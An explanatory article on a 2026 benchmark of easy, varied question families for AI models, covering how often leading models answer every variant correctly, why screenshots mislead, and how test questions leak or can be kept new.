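In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test that combines repeated runs with several versions of each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives 18 models 544 easy prompts, grouped into 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

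The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. With four attempts at each prompt, they could solve every family. But they got all 16 answers right, on four prompts with four attempts each, for only 85.8% of families on average. On this measure, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 reached 18.6%.

The drop to 85.8% is smaller than it would be if errors were spread evenly, so they must be concentrated in some of the families. A model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). Astra got 2.2% of single answers wrong and failed 7.6% of families. If all its errors were in those families, it got about 29% of the answers in them wrong.

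These figures don't show that people are more reliable than models. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the scores of the five best models. A fair comparison would measure how often one person gets all 16 answers right.

The failure rates also don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also chose questions on which a failure would seem absurd.

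About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, which have little to do with hidden constraints. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects 23%. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. A model that miscounts the mugs without steam in a photo may understand mugs and steam but misread the picture. A plain-text question, like the one about the phone, avoids this problem.

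The variations also keep the original question's logic, so, unlike minimal pairs, they don't test whether a model changes its answer when a constraint disappears.

### What one screenshot can show

People usually see these questions in screenshots of a single answer. Suppose a model gets a question right 97% of the time and 1,000 people ask it. About 30 will get a wrong answer, and they are the most likely to post a screenshot. A real screenshot therefore shows only that the model can fail.

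A screenshot of a right answer is no better. If Astra was wrong 29% of the time in its unreliable families, a single answer from one of them would be right about seven times out of ten. Sonar's one right answer about the car wash would have been just as misleading on its own.

Screenshots also leave out earlier messages, saved memories and often the reasoning setting, any of which can change the answer. They are still a good source of ideas for tests. Kelly and colleagues collected widely shared posts of models' mistakes, then wrote new questions to test the abilities that seemed to be involved.

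### How a question stops being new

Publishing a question is the most obvious way to lose its novelty. The phone question is now in print with its answer, so a tester who wants to use the idea should write a different version.

Discussing a test question publicly spoils it more than publishing the question alone, because people explain the answer. For example, IBM's article on the car-wash question also describes a puzzle from Instagram about a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom. The article explains that the cup is upside down, which is all a model needs to learn to solve the puzzle.

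Unpublished questions can also reach AI companies through testing, because testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company's servers. Kelly and colleagues tried their original questions on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026, so all three companies had received them months before the exam came out. Outsiders can't check whether any of the companies trained on them. Keeping the answers secret adds little protection for easy questions, since anyone who receives one can answer it.

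### Keeping questions new

A tester can keep the questions private and reuse them. This makes the scores of different models easy to compare, but outsiders have to trust the questions and the answer key. By contrast, the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, were public, so the research organization FutureHouse could examine them. In 2025, it estimated that about 30% of the answers to those questions could be wrong, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The exam's team partly replicated this finding.

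The exam also has a private set of questions, which Scale Labs says is meant to measure how much models have overfit to the public ones. But its leaderboard shows results only for the public questions, so readers can't compare the two.

Testing offline gives better protection. As ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* explains, programs in its 2024 contest had no internet access, and the foundation kept its scoring puzzles private. The strongest commercial models can't be tested this way because they run only on their developers' servers.

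*Humanity's First Exam* is a compromise, with 112 public prompts and 432 private ones. If the answer key were wrong for 5% of all the prompts, the public set would almost certainly include at least one of the errors, and five or six on average. Outsiders can therefore detect common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. They also can't check how Google's own models score on the private prompts. According to the paper's acknowledgments, the team used Gemini to help audit the dataset.

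Another remedy is to use each question in only one round of tests and then publish everything, including the models' full answers. Outsiders can check all of it, but they can't repeat the test on a later model under the same conditions. Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare, because one set of questions may be harder than another.

Testers can also write new variants for each round and publish the method, so that outsiders can make their own variants and repeat the test. This works only if the variants differ in more than their details, because training Olmo 3 on duplicates of some murder mysteries also helped it with the others. Replacing the tablet with a laptop would therefore do little to make the phone question new again, while the question about kitchen scales at least changes the object and the cue.

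New questions can come from the public too. Google is offering $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong, with a deadline of 15 December 2026. Contributors must try their questions on the models first, so the companies that run the models will receive many of the questions before the organizers do.

These remedies work better together. A tester could write 60 families, use 40 of them in the first round and then publish 20 of those. The second round would include the 20 published families, the 20 used but unpublished ones and the 20 that no model has seen. If the tester assigned families to the three groups at random, differences in difficulty should mostly average out. A new model that does much better on the published families than on the others has probably benefited from their publication. If it also does better on the used but unpublished families than on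 the unseen ones, those questions may have leaked through the companies' servers. With 20 families in each group, though, the test would detect only large differences.
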